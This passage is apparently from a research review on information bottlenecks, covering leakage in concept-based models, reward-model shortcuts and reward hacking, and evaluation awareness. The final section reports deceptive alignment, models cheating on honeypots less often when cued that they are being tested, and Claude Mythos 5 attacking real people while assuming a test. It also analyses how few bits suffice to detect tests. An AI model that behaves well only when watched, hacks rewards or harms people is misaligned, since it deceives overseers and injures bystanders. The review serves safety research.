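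Concept accuracy does not reveal this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared two models trained on computer-generated images of simple objects, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and label correctly. When the researchers replaced the concept scores with the true values, 0 or 1, the first model still predicted every label correctly, but the second model's label accuracy fell to about 33%. Since the predicted concepts were already correct, the replacement removed only the decimals, which the second model had relied on.

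Parisini and colleagues also describe how this could harm patients. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so training may encode that information in the score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about the spread.

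### How to measure leakage

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information that the predicted concept scores Ĉ give about the label Y beyond what the true concepts C already give. The paper estimates leakage by training one classifier to predict the label from C and another from C and Ĉ together, then comparing their losses. On artificial data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates usually changed in the expected direction, but they depended on the kind of classifier. Some were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

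Parisini and colleagues use two simpler measures. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) measures how much more information a concept's score carries about the label than the true concept does, as a share of the label's entropy, averaged over concepts. Interconcept leakage (ICL) measures how much more information two concepts' scores carry about each other than the true concepts do.

Two older measures use probes to look for information about other concepts on the list:

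- The oracle impurity score (OIS) trains a small neural network for each pair of concepts to predict one concept from the other's score. It compares the results with predictions from the other concept's true value. Zero means no difference.
- The niche impurity score (NIS) sets aside the scores most closely related to a concept and tests how well a classifier can predict the concept from the rest. A value of 0.5 means no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect prediction.

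Neither older measure captures information about the label or about anything missing from the concept list, such as the background in the bird example. Parisini and colleagues tested both on models that cannot leak, because they pass on only yes-or-no values and their two networks train separately. OIS was well above zero for these models, about as high as for leaky models, and NIS was high. NIS also tended to be lower for models with more leakage. On the bird photographs, CTL had a correlation of 0.72 with the accuracy that models lost when all their concepts were corrected, compared with 0.44 for OIS.

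CTL can miss problems too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied it to four designs and found the lowest value, 0.0017, for an energy-based model, while the others ranged from 0.05 to 0.11. The energy-based model scored well only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

### A penalty on everything except the concept

Raising λ reduced leakage in Parisini and colleagues' experiments but did not eliminate it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) explains why the standard loss does not guarantee that leakage is eliminated. The loss requires each unit z_j to predict its concept c_j but does not prevent z_j from encoding other information. In the worst case, z_j could encode the whole input and still satisfy the loss.

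They add a compression penalty for each unit,

γ·KL[p(z_j|x)‖q(z_j|c_j)],

where γ is its weight. VIB pulls every code towards the same Gaussian, so all information has a cost. Here the Gaussian depends on the true concept, with its centre at +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Conveying the concept therefore costs nothing, and any other variation does. With a standard deviation of one, the penalty is half the squared distance between the encoder's mean and the centre. Its average is an upper bound on I(Z_j;X|C_j), the information in the unit about the input beyond its concept.

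A developer who uses this penalty labels what may stay in the representation and does not have to list every shortcut that should go. If the penalty reached zero for every unit, the layer would depend on the input only through the true concepts, and for any sensitive attribute S,

I(Z;S) ≤ I(C;S).

The concepts themselves can still reveal S, just as other inputs can after a developer deletes S.

The penalty cannot reach zero when the input leaves a concept uncertain. If a blurred photograph gives an 85% chance of black wings, the mean that minimises the expected penalty is 0.85 × 3 − 0.15 × 3 = 2.1. The unit then carries information about the encoder's uncertainty that the true concept does not, and the label predictor may be able to use it.

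Almudévar and colleagues tested the penalty on five sets of images, including photographs of birds (CUB) and animals (AwA2) and computer-generated scenes (MPI3D and Shapes3D). They left some attributes that help with the task off the concept list, then trained small networks to predict these attributes from the true concepts, with and without access to Z. Leakage in the table is the share of the uncertainty about the omitted attributes that Z removes. All figures are percentages.

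| Dataset | Leakage, no penalty | Leakage, weak penalty | Leakage, strong penalty | Task accuracy, no penalty | Task accuracy, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On the generated scenes, the strong penalty removed all the leakage the networks could detect. Accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, which shows how heavily the ordinary model had relied on leakage while appearing to base its predictions on its concepts. Without the penalty, attributes irrelevant to the task also leaked (7.4% on MPI3D and 20.6% on Shapes3D), but even the weak penalty reduced this to zero. The theory predicts this for nuisances, because dropping them does not reduce accuracy.

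The penalty barely worked on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that the encoder may not be powerful enough for such varied images. Uncertainty about the concepts may also contribute, since the models predicted only 85% of them correctly, compared with 100% on the generated scenes.

Unlike the ordinary models, the models with the penalty also add noise to each unit, which may explain part of the difference between them. The noise does not explain why leakage on MPI3D fell further as the penalty grew, because the amount of noise stayed the same.

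The energy-based design that had almost no CTL did badly in this test. On Shapes3D, its representation removed 47% of the uncertainty about the omitted attributes, more than twice as much as the ordinary concept model's did.

The penalty also made manual corrections more reliable. In an ordinary model, users typically replace a score with a value near the top or bottom of its usual range, and correcting many concepts this way sometimes increased the error. With the penalty, they can use +3 or −3, the values assigned to "yes" and "no" in training. Weak and medium penalties gave the best results, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. On AwA2, which had little leakage to begin with, corrections worked about equally well for all the methods.

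### A penalty on all the information in the scores

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) report broader gains from a more conventional penalty, β·I(X;Ĉ), on all the information the scores carry about the input. One version, IB_B, replaces the information terms with a bound made up of prediction losses and the entropy of the scores. The other, IB_E, keeps the usual losses and adds a direct estimate of I(X;Ĉ). The encoder adds noise to each score, as in VIB, and the estimate compares the probability of the noisy scores given their own image with their probability across a random batch of images.

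Unlike the penalty of Almudévar and colleagues, this one treats concepts and other information alike. If a leaked detail helps predict the label, the improvement in prediction can therefore outweigh the penalty for keeping it, just as it can for a forbidden cue under the ordinary IB objective.

Galliamov and colleagues added the penalties to several kinds of concept model and tested them on CUB, AwA2 and aPY, a set of images in 32 varied classes. Species accuracy on CUB rose for every kind of model. For jointly trained models with soft scores, it rose from 70.8% to 72.7% with IB_B and 72.6% with IB_E. On aPY, the accuracy of these models rose from 79.7% to 85.0% with IB_B and 86.0% with IB_E. On AwA2, accuracy hardly changed and sometimes fell slightly. Concept accuracy mostly stayed within about one percentage point of the original.

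The study measured leakage with OIS and NIS, first with all the concepts and then without the half that was most informative about the label. When concepts are missing, the model can gain more accuracy by encoding extra information in the remaining scores. The table shows the results on CUB, multiplied by 100, without and with IB_B. IntCEM represents each concept as a vector and is trained with simulated corrections.

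| Model | OIS, all concepts | NIS, all concepts | OIS, best half removed | NIS, best half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft scores, joint training | 4.7 → 2.0 | 66.3 → 62.3 | 16.3 → 13.3 | 78.4 → 72.8 |
| Yes-or-no scores, separate training | 3.8 → 3.6 | 65.2 → 65.0 | 14.3 → 14.0 | 74.2 → 73.2 |
| IntCEM | 8.7 → 6.2 | 75.4 → 70.0 | 20.9 → 17.2 | 80.2 → 76.7 |

Removing a random half gave similar improvements. For soft scores with joint training, OIS fell from 13.0 to 11.0 and NIS from 74.2 to 71.9. IB_E did about as well as IB_B throughout.

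These are some of the most favourable results for compression in this field, but the leakage measures are weak. The probes behind them look only for other named concepts, so a score could still encode the background or the label. The table also shows the fault that Parisini and colleagues found. Yes-or-no scores with separate training should not leak at all, yet their OIS of 3.8 is almost twice that of the soft model with the penalty. (An appendix says that all the trained models passed soft scores to the label predictor, so it is unclear how hard these "hard" models were.)

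The measured information does not clearly support compression as the cause either. The penalty should reduce I(X;Ĉ), and estimates of it were lower with the penalty in IntCEM but higher in the jointly trained model with soft scores. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the soft-score model compresses too much without the penalty and loses useful features, while with the penalty it keeps what matters and drops the rest. That may be true, but lower total information cannot explain the lower leakage in this model.

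Raising the penalty strength β from 0.1 to 0.9 also made little difference to species accuracy on CUB, which stayed between 72.2% and 72.9%. Galliamov and colleagues called the comparison inconclusive. They did not report leakage for different values of β, or results for a model with the added noise but no penalty. Noise could reduce leakage by itself, because it blurs small differences like that between 0.99 and 0.999.

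The baselines also have problems. For two kinds of model, the leakage figures without the penalty are identical on CUB and AwA2 to the last decimal, although the datasets have different images and concepts. The averages for aPY are all within 0.1 of those for AwA2, even though NIS often varies by one or two points between runs. Until someone explains these matches, the results on AwA2 and aPY add little to those on CUB. The accuracy baselines come from earlier papers. Training the soft model for 1,000 epochs instead of 100 raised its accuracy on CUB from 70.8% to 79.5%, and the penalties then added only 1.1 to 1.5 points.

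Correcting concepts by hand provides better evidence because it tests how the model behaves without relying on a probe. Averaged over different numbers of corrected concept groups, accuracy on CUB was 54.4% for the ordinary soft model, 65.6% with IB_B and 64.6% with IB_E. However, Galliamov and colleagues say accuracy rises steadily as users correct more groups, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 65.6% for a model that scored 72.7% with no corrections.

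### The case for keeping the leak

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. Without leakage, a model with an incomplete list has to be inaccurate, and few people would use it. For example, it could not reliably recognise reptiles if "scales" were missing from the list.

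Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the layer holds whatever the input reveals about the label beyond the concepts, and each concept's own information is in the part of the layer that a correction changes. To encourage this, training also minimizes the classification loss the model would have if a user corrected every concept.

A short derivation shows what this loss rewards. Let R be the part of the layer that corrections leave alone. After all the corrections, the label predictor sees the true concepts C and R, and the lowest loss it can reach is

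H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

H(Y|C) depends only on the data, so training reduces the loss by putting more information about the label into R. A compression penalty discourages this.

The main experiment kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. One model had 500 extra units with no assigned meaning alongside its 22 concept scores. Trained with the new loss, it identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model that used only the concepts and whose two networks were trained separately. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the one with extra units was also more accurate when users corrected concepts. Without the new loss, several leaky designs barely responded to corrections. Similar patterns appeared on four further tasks, although some models in which corrections overwrite the leaked information lost accuracy as users corrected concepts.

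These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they are weaker evidence that people can understand the model. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the label predictors' five largest weights for each species and found that the leaky and leak-free models shared 4.3 of them on average, nearly as many as two leak-free models trained from different random starting points (4.5). But the leaky model was 26 percentage points more accurate, and that advantage must come mostly from the 500 unnamed units. Comparing only the largest weights can miss this contribution, because many small weights can matter as much as a few large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leak-free model with an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain the right answer either.

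Parisini and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a task is unsuitable for a concept-based approach if its list of concepts is incomplete and nobody can extend it. They also warn that models that represent concepts as vectors can respond well to corrections despite severe leakage, so a good response does not show that the decision is based on the concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga does not dispute that leakage may let in shortcuts or cause problems with fairness and privacy, but treats these as general problems of neural networks. They are the main problem when the concern is information a model should not use. Suppose the list contains only the permitted cue A from the first section, and the forbidden cue S matches the label 95% of the time. Once A is known, S adds 0.298 bits about the label, and the new loss rewards the model for storing all 0.298 bits in R. Leakage that is "benign" in its effect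 on accuracy and corrections can therefore still include information the model is not allowed to use.

### Forcing concepts to be yes or no

Even if each score is rounded to 0 or 1 before the label predictor sees it, 112 yes-or-no values can still carry up to 112 bits. If the two networks train together, the encoder can learn to get some concepts wrong to pass extra information to the label predictor. A model with 95.6% concept accuracy makes about five mistakes per bird, and which five it makes could in principle carry 27 bits. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may occur whatever form the concepts take, though Makonnen and colleagues note that it is weaker with yes-or-no values.

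Training the networks separately prevents them from developing such a code. The encoder is trained without the labels, and the label predictor is trained on the true concepts, so the predictor cannot learn what a particular pattern of mistakes by the encoder might mean.

Using yes-or-no scores with separate training lowers accuracy. In the baselines that Galliamov and colleagues used for CUB, this combination reached 64.4%, compared with 70.8% for soft scores with joint training. A strong penalty on leakage has a similar effect. In tests on MPI3D by Almudévar and colleagues, two designs that pass on only yes-or-no values scored 24.2%, compared with 24.9% for the strong penalty. In both cases, the lost accuracy had depended on information outside the concept list.

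Rounding does not remove the extra information from the unrounded values. In those two designs, these values still reduced uncertainty about the omitted attributes by 24% and 28% on MPI3D, compared with zero under the strong penalty. Rounding with separate training is simpler and more dependable than a penalty if the only concern is what the label predictor acts on. However, rounding offers no protection if other people can obtain the unrounded values, and the penalty has so far made only a small difference on real photographs.

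## Reward models: filtering out length and other shortcuts

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and further training adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. If the score depends partly on length, the answers get longer whether or not they get better. Developers cannot foresee every shortcut of this kind, so some have put an information bottleneck inside the reward model. Training the language model is a demanding test of the bottleneck because, much like the attacks on image classifiers, it keeps exploiting whatever raises the score.

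### How length comes to earn reward

To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They usually take an existing language model and add a layer that turns its last hidden state into a single number, the reward r. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

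σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

People tend to prefer detailed answers, which are usually longer. Length therefore predicts their choices even if nobody values it for its own sake, and a reward model that relies on length will also reward padding. Flattery, lists and bold type can earn reward in the same way. Refusing harmless requests can too, if the preference data contain many harmful requests.

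When reinforcement learning exploits such flaws, it causes over-optimisation, also called reward hacking. The answers improve at first, then get worse while the reward keeps rising. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty that limits how far the language model's word probabilities can move from their starting values. This penalty, which is separate from the KL term in VIB, restricts useful changes as well as harmful ones.

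### A bottleneck before the score

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, placed a variational bottleneck between the last hidden state and the reward. A linear layer turns the hidden state into a mean and a spread for each of 128 coordinates. The model draws a noisy code Z from these, and a small network computes the reward from Z. The stated objective is to maximise

I(Z;Y) − β·I(X;Z|Y),

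where Y records which answer the person preferred. The second term is the superfluous information that the conditional entropy bottleneck also penalises. In practice, Miao and colleagues replaced it with VIB's upper bound on I(X;Z), so the penalty covers useful information too. If A is the preferred answer, the loss for each pair is

−log σ(r(A) − r(B)) + β·(KL for A + KL for B).

They got their best results with β = 0.1.

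This loss limits how much information a code can hold. An empty code gives both answers the same reward, so its prediction loss is one bit per pair. For a code to have a lower total loss at β = 0.1, its KL terms must average less than 10 bits per pair, or about five bits per answer. That is far too little to store the text but enough to record whether the answer is long, which takes only one bit.

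Length also correlates with people's choices, so compression reliably drops it only if it adds nothing to the model's predictions once the model has captured the answer's quality. That is unlikely here because, on the helpfulness data in these experiments, both the ordinary reward model and InfoRM predicted only about 74% of people's choices. Neither captured quality fully, so length could still improve their predictions.

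### Tests against over-optimisation

Nobody can measure true quality at every step of training, so Miao and colleagues first ran a simulation in which a larger "gold" reward model replaced human judges. It picked the better answer in each pair, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. In one version, they randomly reversed 25% of the choices.

With an ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell while the model's own score kept rising, and the reversed choices made this much worse. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising. InfoRM also did better than an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, at every penalty strength tested.

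Random reversals are not a shortcut, though, because they correlate with nothing in the text. Resisting them shows that the bottleneck makes the reward model memorise fewer errors. The gold model may also use shortcuts, and a shortcut that both models share cannot be detected from a rising gold score.

The main tests of InfoRM used real human preferences, and GPT-4 compared the finished language models' answers. On prompts about helpfulness, the model trained with InfoRM won 54.5% of comparisons and lost 12.0% against one trained with an ordinary reward model. When the ordinary model also had a well-tuned KL penalty, InfoRM won 49.0% and lost 19.5%. Against WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, InfoRM won 30.3% and lost 29.2% on a set of general instructions.

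Mostly the same team extended the work to more language models in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025). The table shows how InfoRM without a KL penalty did against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, as percentages of comparisons.

| Language model | Helpfulness: won | Helpfulness: tied | Helpfulness: lost | Harmlessness: won | Harmlessness: tied | Harmlessness: lost |
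|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 | 25.7 | 9.9 | 34.9 | 36.7 | 28.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 | 20.4 | 9.1 | 37.6 | 29.5 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 | 23.2 | 14.7 | 29.7 | 32.5 | 37.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 | 24.8 | 12.1 | 25.1 | 47.6 | 27.3 |

InfoRM won clearly on helpfulness, but on harmlessness it lost slightly more often than it won with two of the four models. Its quality on harmlessness prompts also declined late in training, which Miao and colleagues attribute to reward hacking that the bottleneck did not prevent.

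In the 2024 experiments, language models trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers on twelve sets of prompts than those trained with an ordinary reward model. Miao and colleagues take this as evidence that the bottleneck filters out length. The result fits that explanation, but answers also tend to get longer with over-optimisation in general, so anything that slows over-optimisation would shorten them, even if the code still recorded their length.

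### Hacked answers as outliers

The bottleneck also gave Miao and colleagues a way to monitor training. They asked GPT-4 to pick out over-optimised answers, meaning those that were too cautious, were repetitive or missed the point of the request. On all sixteen datasets, most of these answers lay far from the language model's answers from before reinforcement learning in InfoRM's compressed space. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's hidden states were a much less reliable sign of over-optimisation.

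They turned this into a number, the Cluster Separation Index, in three steps.

1. Group the language model's current answers into clusters in the compressed space.
2. Measure the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from before reinforcement learning.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, and add up the results.

In one run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, just as outliers appeared. A simple rule can stop training when the index changes by more than ten times its average change up to that point.

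The 2025 paper replaces the index with a statistical test. The test measures how far each answer lies from the original answers, relative to their spread in each direction, and flags any answer at a distance that fewer than 1% of the originals should reach. Miao and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of this distance from the reward during training. With this penalty, InfoRM won 42.1% of comparisons and lost 18.8% against the ordinary model with a KL penalty, on harmlessness prompts with Llama3-8B. This is a clear improvement on the results in the table.

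The outliers are useful for monitoring, but they also show that compression did not erase the unwanted properties. If the code contained no trace of repetition or excess caution, it could not separate answers with these faults from the rest. The training data contain few such answers, so the penalty does little to limit how their codes can differ, just as it did little to limit the codes of attacked images.

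A distance of this kind detects answers that are unlike the original ones, whether or not they are worse. It could miss a shortcut that stays within the normal range, such as making every answer slightly longer than necessary. Subtracting the distance from the reward may also favour hacking that the monitor cannot detect.

### What a sparse autoencoder finds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for listing what a layer represents. It approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions, called features, from a large dictionary, and a sparsity rule keeps most of the weights at zero. To interpret a feature, researchers read the texts that give it the largest weights and try to name what those texts have in common, such as refusals or bulleted lists.

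In *Compression at a Cost* (2026), Liu and Shukla trained SAEs on the representations just before and after the bottleneck in reward models that had learned from safety preferences. They tracked which features survived at different values of β. They reported a 100% drop in spurious structures, but features relevant to safety also became weaker. The compressed model with the best β also had a lower mean score than an ordinary reward model on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better answer a higher score.

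Information may remain in a model even when the amount SAEs find drops by 100%. SAEs lose some information, and according to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, even the full set of features leaves a little of the variation in reward unexplained. SAEs also "learn whatever reconstructs the activation distribution", in the words of *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026). A direction that accounts for little of the variation in activations may therefore get no feature of its own.

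The noise in a bottleneck makes this more likely. Suppose a code has 128 coordinates and contains only noise with standard deviation one, except that the mean of one coordinate is +1 for long answers and −1 for short ones. Length then accounts for only 0.8% of the variance, so leaving it out barely increases an SAE's reconstruction error. But a linear probe could classify answers as long or short with 84% accuracy, and the network that computes the reward could use the same coordinate.

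A feature that researchers would call "detailed explanation" and not count as spurious could also still encode length. A probe trained to predict length from the code would better test whether length information remains. To test whether the reward depends on length, a researcher could pad an answer without adding content and see whether its score rises.

The RewardBench result conflicts with the 2025 InfoRM paper, which found higher accuracy with the bottleneck for all four language models. The gain was 3.8 percentage points for Llama2-7B (from 64.9% to 68.7%) and 1.2 for Qwen2.5-7B (from 77.3% to 78.5%). The training data may explain the difference, since Miao and colleagues trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas Liu and Shukla used safety preferences. If Y records only which answer is safer, most of what distinguishes good reasoning from bad is irrelevant to Y, and a bottleneck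 is supposed to discard irrelevant information. This cannot explain why the safety features became weaker, but a noisy encoder often blurs even the information it keeps.

RewardBench accuracy is also only a rough guide to how a reward model will behave in reinforcement learning, because it depends on which answer scores highest and not on the margin. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models whose spread of scores shrank by a factor of three to six after further training, while their accuracy on a later version of the benchmark fell by less than 5.5 points.

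### A penalty on named biases

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, a paper accepted at the 2026 ICLR conference, object that general compression "cannot guarantee the mitigation of inductive biases", because its objective places no explicit constraint on the biased attribute. The two-cue example in the first section supports them. Their own method, DIR, is a targeted penalty. It maximises

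I(Ŷ;X) − λ·I(Ŷ;B),

where X is a prompt with two answers, Ŷ is the reward model's prediction of which answer people prefer, and B is a named bias, such as whether the preferred answer is the longer one.

The first term leads to the ordinary training loss. For the second, Li and colleagues train a small classifier to predict B from the difference between the two answers' hidden states. The penalty is the average log-probability that the classifier gives to the true B, minus the average it gives to values of B taken from other pairs. If the classifier were perfect, the penalty would be an upper bound on the information about B in the hidden states, and so in the prediction. A real classifier may miss some of that information, as the adversaries in fairness research did.

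DIR had a modest effect on length bias. On RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.533 with ordinary training to 0.468 with DIR, the lowest of the methods compared. Zero is not necessarily the right target, since a longer answer can be better. In the training data, the preferred answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt), so the tendency to favor longer answers does not simply copy that average.

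Raising λ from 1 to 10 mostly changed which pairs the reward model got wrong. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 64.4% on RM-Bench's hard pairs but fell from 88.9% to 74.9% on the easy ones, where simple cues usually point to the right answer. The average over the three difficulty levels went from 70.1% to 70.2%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found a similar pattern in two other methods that target length, which often lost accuracy when the better answer was longer and gained it when the better answer was shorter.

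### Compression against a named penalty

Li and colleagues also tested InfoRM, which they did not develop, though they had a rival method to promote. In their clearest experiment, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one answer in some of the training pairs and varied how often the answer with the phrase was the preferred one. At test time, they measured accuracy on unaltered pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the worse answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent when 80% of the training pairs contained the phrase.

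| How often the phrase marked the preferred answer | Ordinary, unaltered | Ordinary, phrase added | InfoRM, unaltered | InfoRM, phrase added | DIR, unaltered | DIR, phrase added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3 | 90.7 | 89.5 | 91.9 | 88.0 | 92.2 |
| 50% | 86.3 | 85.3 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 86.2 | 90.3 |
| 70% | 86.4 | 79.7 | 86.4 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 86.2 |

In the last row, the phrase is a spurious cue that predicts people's choices. Adding it to the worse answer lowered the ordinary reward model's score by 6.7 points, InfoRM's by 2.4 and DIR's by 1.0. General compression therefore removed most of the dependence on the phrase without anyone having to specify it as a cue to remove. On the altered pairs, InfoRM beat the ordinary model in all nine settings, and DIR beat InfoRM in eight.

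A rough calculation suggests that compression worked here because the phrase was a weak cue, and a penalty on total information works best against weak cues. In the last row, the phrase provides 0.8 × (1 − h(0.7)), or 0.095 bits, about which answer people preferred. Recording whether each answer contains it takes about 1.94 bits per pair, so an encoder that can only keep or drop whole cues would discard the phrase at any β above about 0.05. If every pair contained the phrase and it marked the preferred answer 95% of the time, it would provide 0.714 bits for two bits of storage, and the encoder could easily keep it at β = 0.1.

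InfoRM did less well when Li and colleagues used the reward models to train language models. They tested two language models on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. With Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score was 62.8% after training with InfoRM and 66.2% with DIR, but most of this gap comes from one set of trivia questions. Without that set, the averages are 66.8% and 67.5%. With the other language model, DIR led by about four points with or without the trivia questions.

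These results are also much weaker than InfoRM's original ones. On a test of conversation, the two language models trained with InfoRM had win rates of 47% and 52% against the models they started from. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues trained for only one pass through 20,000 prompts. A run that short may not lead to over-optimisation even with an ordinary reward model, which would leave little for a bottleneck to prevent.

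### Biases that nobody has named

DIR works well when developers know what to penalise. Li and colleagues added pairs of answers that differed only in bold type and falsely labelled the bold one as better. These pairs made up only 0.7% of the training data, yet an ordinary reward model trained on it preferred bold text in 89% of comparisons. DIR reduced this to 51%, where 50% would mean no preference.

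Penalising several biases at once is harder. When 40% of the training pairs contained the flattering phrase, a reward model with a penalty on flattery alone was 88.6% accurate on the altered pairs. Adding a penalty on length lowered accuracy to 84.4%, slightly above the 82.6% of an ordinary reward model. However, the model with both penalties had the highest overall score on RM-Bench.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that developers cannot anticipate every bias, and that InfoRM does not explicitly separate out the irrelevant factors. Their reward model has two compressed codes and computes the reward from only one. The other is meant to absorb length, flattery and similar properties. The encoder trains against an adversary that tries to predict people's preferences from this second code. Another training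 term rewards the model for reconstructing the original hidden state from the two codes together.

The adversary may work against the purpose of this design. Length predicts people's preferences, so the encoder can defeat the adversary by removing length from the second code. The reconstruction term then encourages the encoder to store length in the first code, which determines the reward. Yang and colleagues still report that their rewards depend less on length and flattery, possibly because of the compression penalty on the first code.

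## Whether a model can be kept from acting on signs that it is being tested

Developers find most shortcuts by testing their models, and the results are misleading if a model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, is one part of situational awareness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) defines situational awareness as a model's skill at identifying which knowledge is relevant to itself and its circumstances, and applying that knowledge when choosing actions.

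Ngo and colleagues explain why a model might learn to behave well only under supervision. Suppose training has given it a goal that its developers would not want. If the model pursues this goal openly, further training will correct it. If it behaves well until release, the goal survives, and people are more likely to trust the model with real work. This strategy, called deceptive alignment, requires the model to notice when training has ended. In a 2001 experiment, evolving computer programs much simpler than such a model also came to recognise when they were being evaluated, and they stopped an unwanted behaviour until the evaluation ended.

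### How much current models notice

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

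Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the answer. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts how Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 for signs that it did act on the answer. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or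 by how much.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, using a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the work very tentative, and the line may have acted partly as a reminder to behave. Still, changing one sentence and observing the model's behaviour gives better evidence of what it acts on than reading its thoughts does.

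A model can also do harm because it wrongly believes it is being tested. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replays of the situation, in which the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Knowing its circumstances better would therefore not have been enough to stop it.

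### At most one bit

A model is either being tested or in real use, so a representation can contain at most one bit about whether the model is being tested. As with sensitive attributes, a limit on total information therefore doesn't restrict what the representation can encode about the setting unless the limit is below one bit. A limit that low would make a language model useless.

A model can change its behaviour substantially with much less than one bit of information. Suppose half of peralice's runs had the extra line and half did not. A record of whether Fable 5.2 cheated would contain only 0.086 bits about whether the line was there. A representation with that much information would be enough to cut cheating by four-fifths. With the penalty weight of 0.1 that worked best in InfoRM, storing it adds less than 0.009 to the loss. The penalty is also small if tests are rare. If one interaction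 in a thousand is a test, recording which ones are tests takes an average of 0.011 bits per interaction.

Signs of a test are also spread throughout the input, in implausible company names, tidy files and tools that return simple answers. Suppose there are 100 such cues, each correctly indicating whether the model is being tested only 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote is right 98% of the time, and 92% of the time if a developer removes half of the cues. A compression penalty discourages the model from storing all 100 cues, but the result of the vote takes at most one bit. So if the model has any use for the cues, the penalty encourages it to combine them into a single judgement about whether it is being tested.

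Some of this context is necessary for the task. A programming assistant should know whether it is working on a practice server or a live one before it deletes a database. The correct answers may also reveal the setting. If the right response is a refusal in half of all tests but in only 1% of real conversations, and the two settings are equally common, then the right response contains 0.279 bits about R. The leakage floor from the fairness literature implies that any representation that determines the right response must contain at least 0.279 bits about R too.

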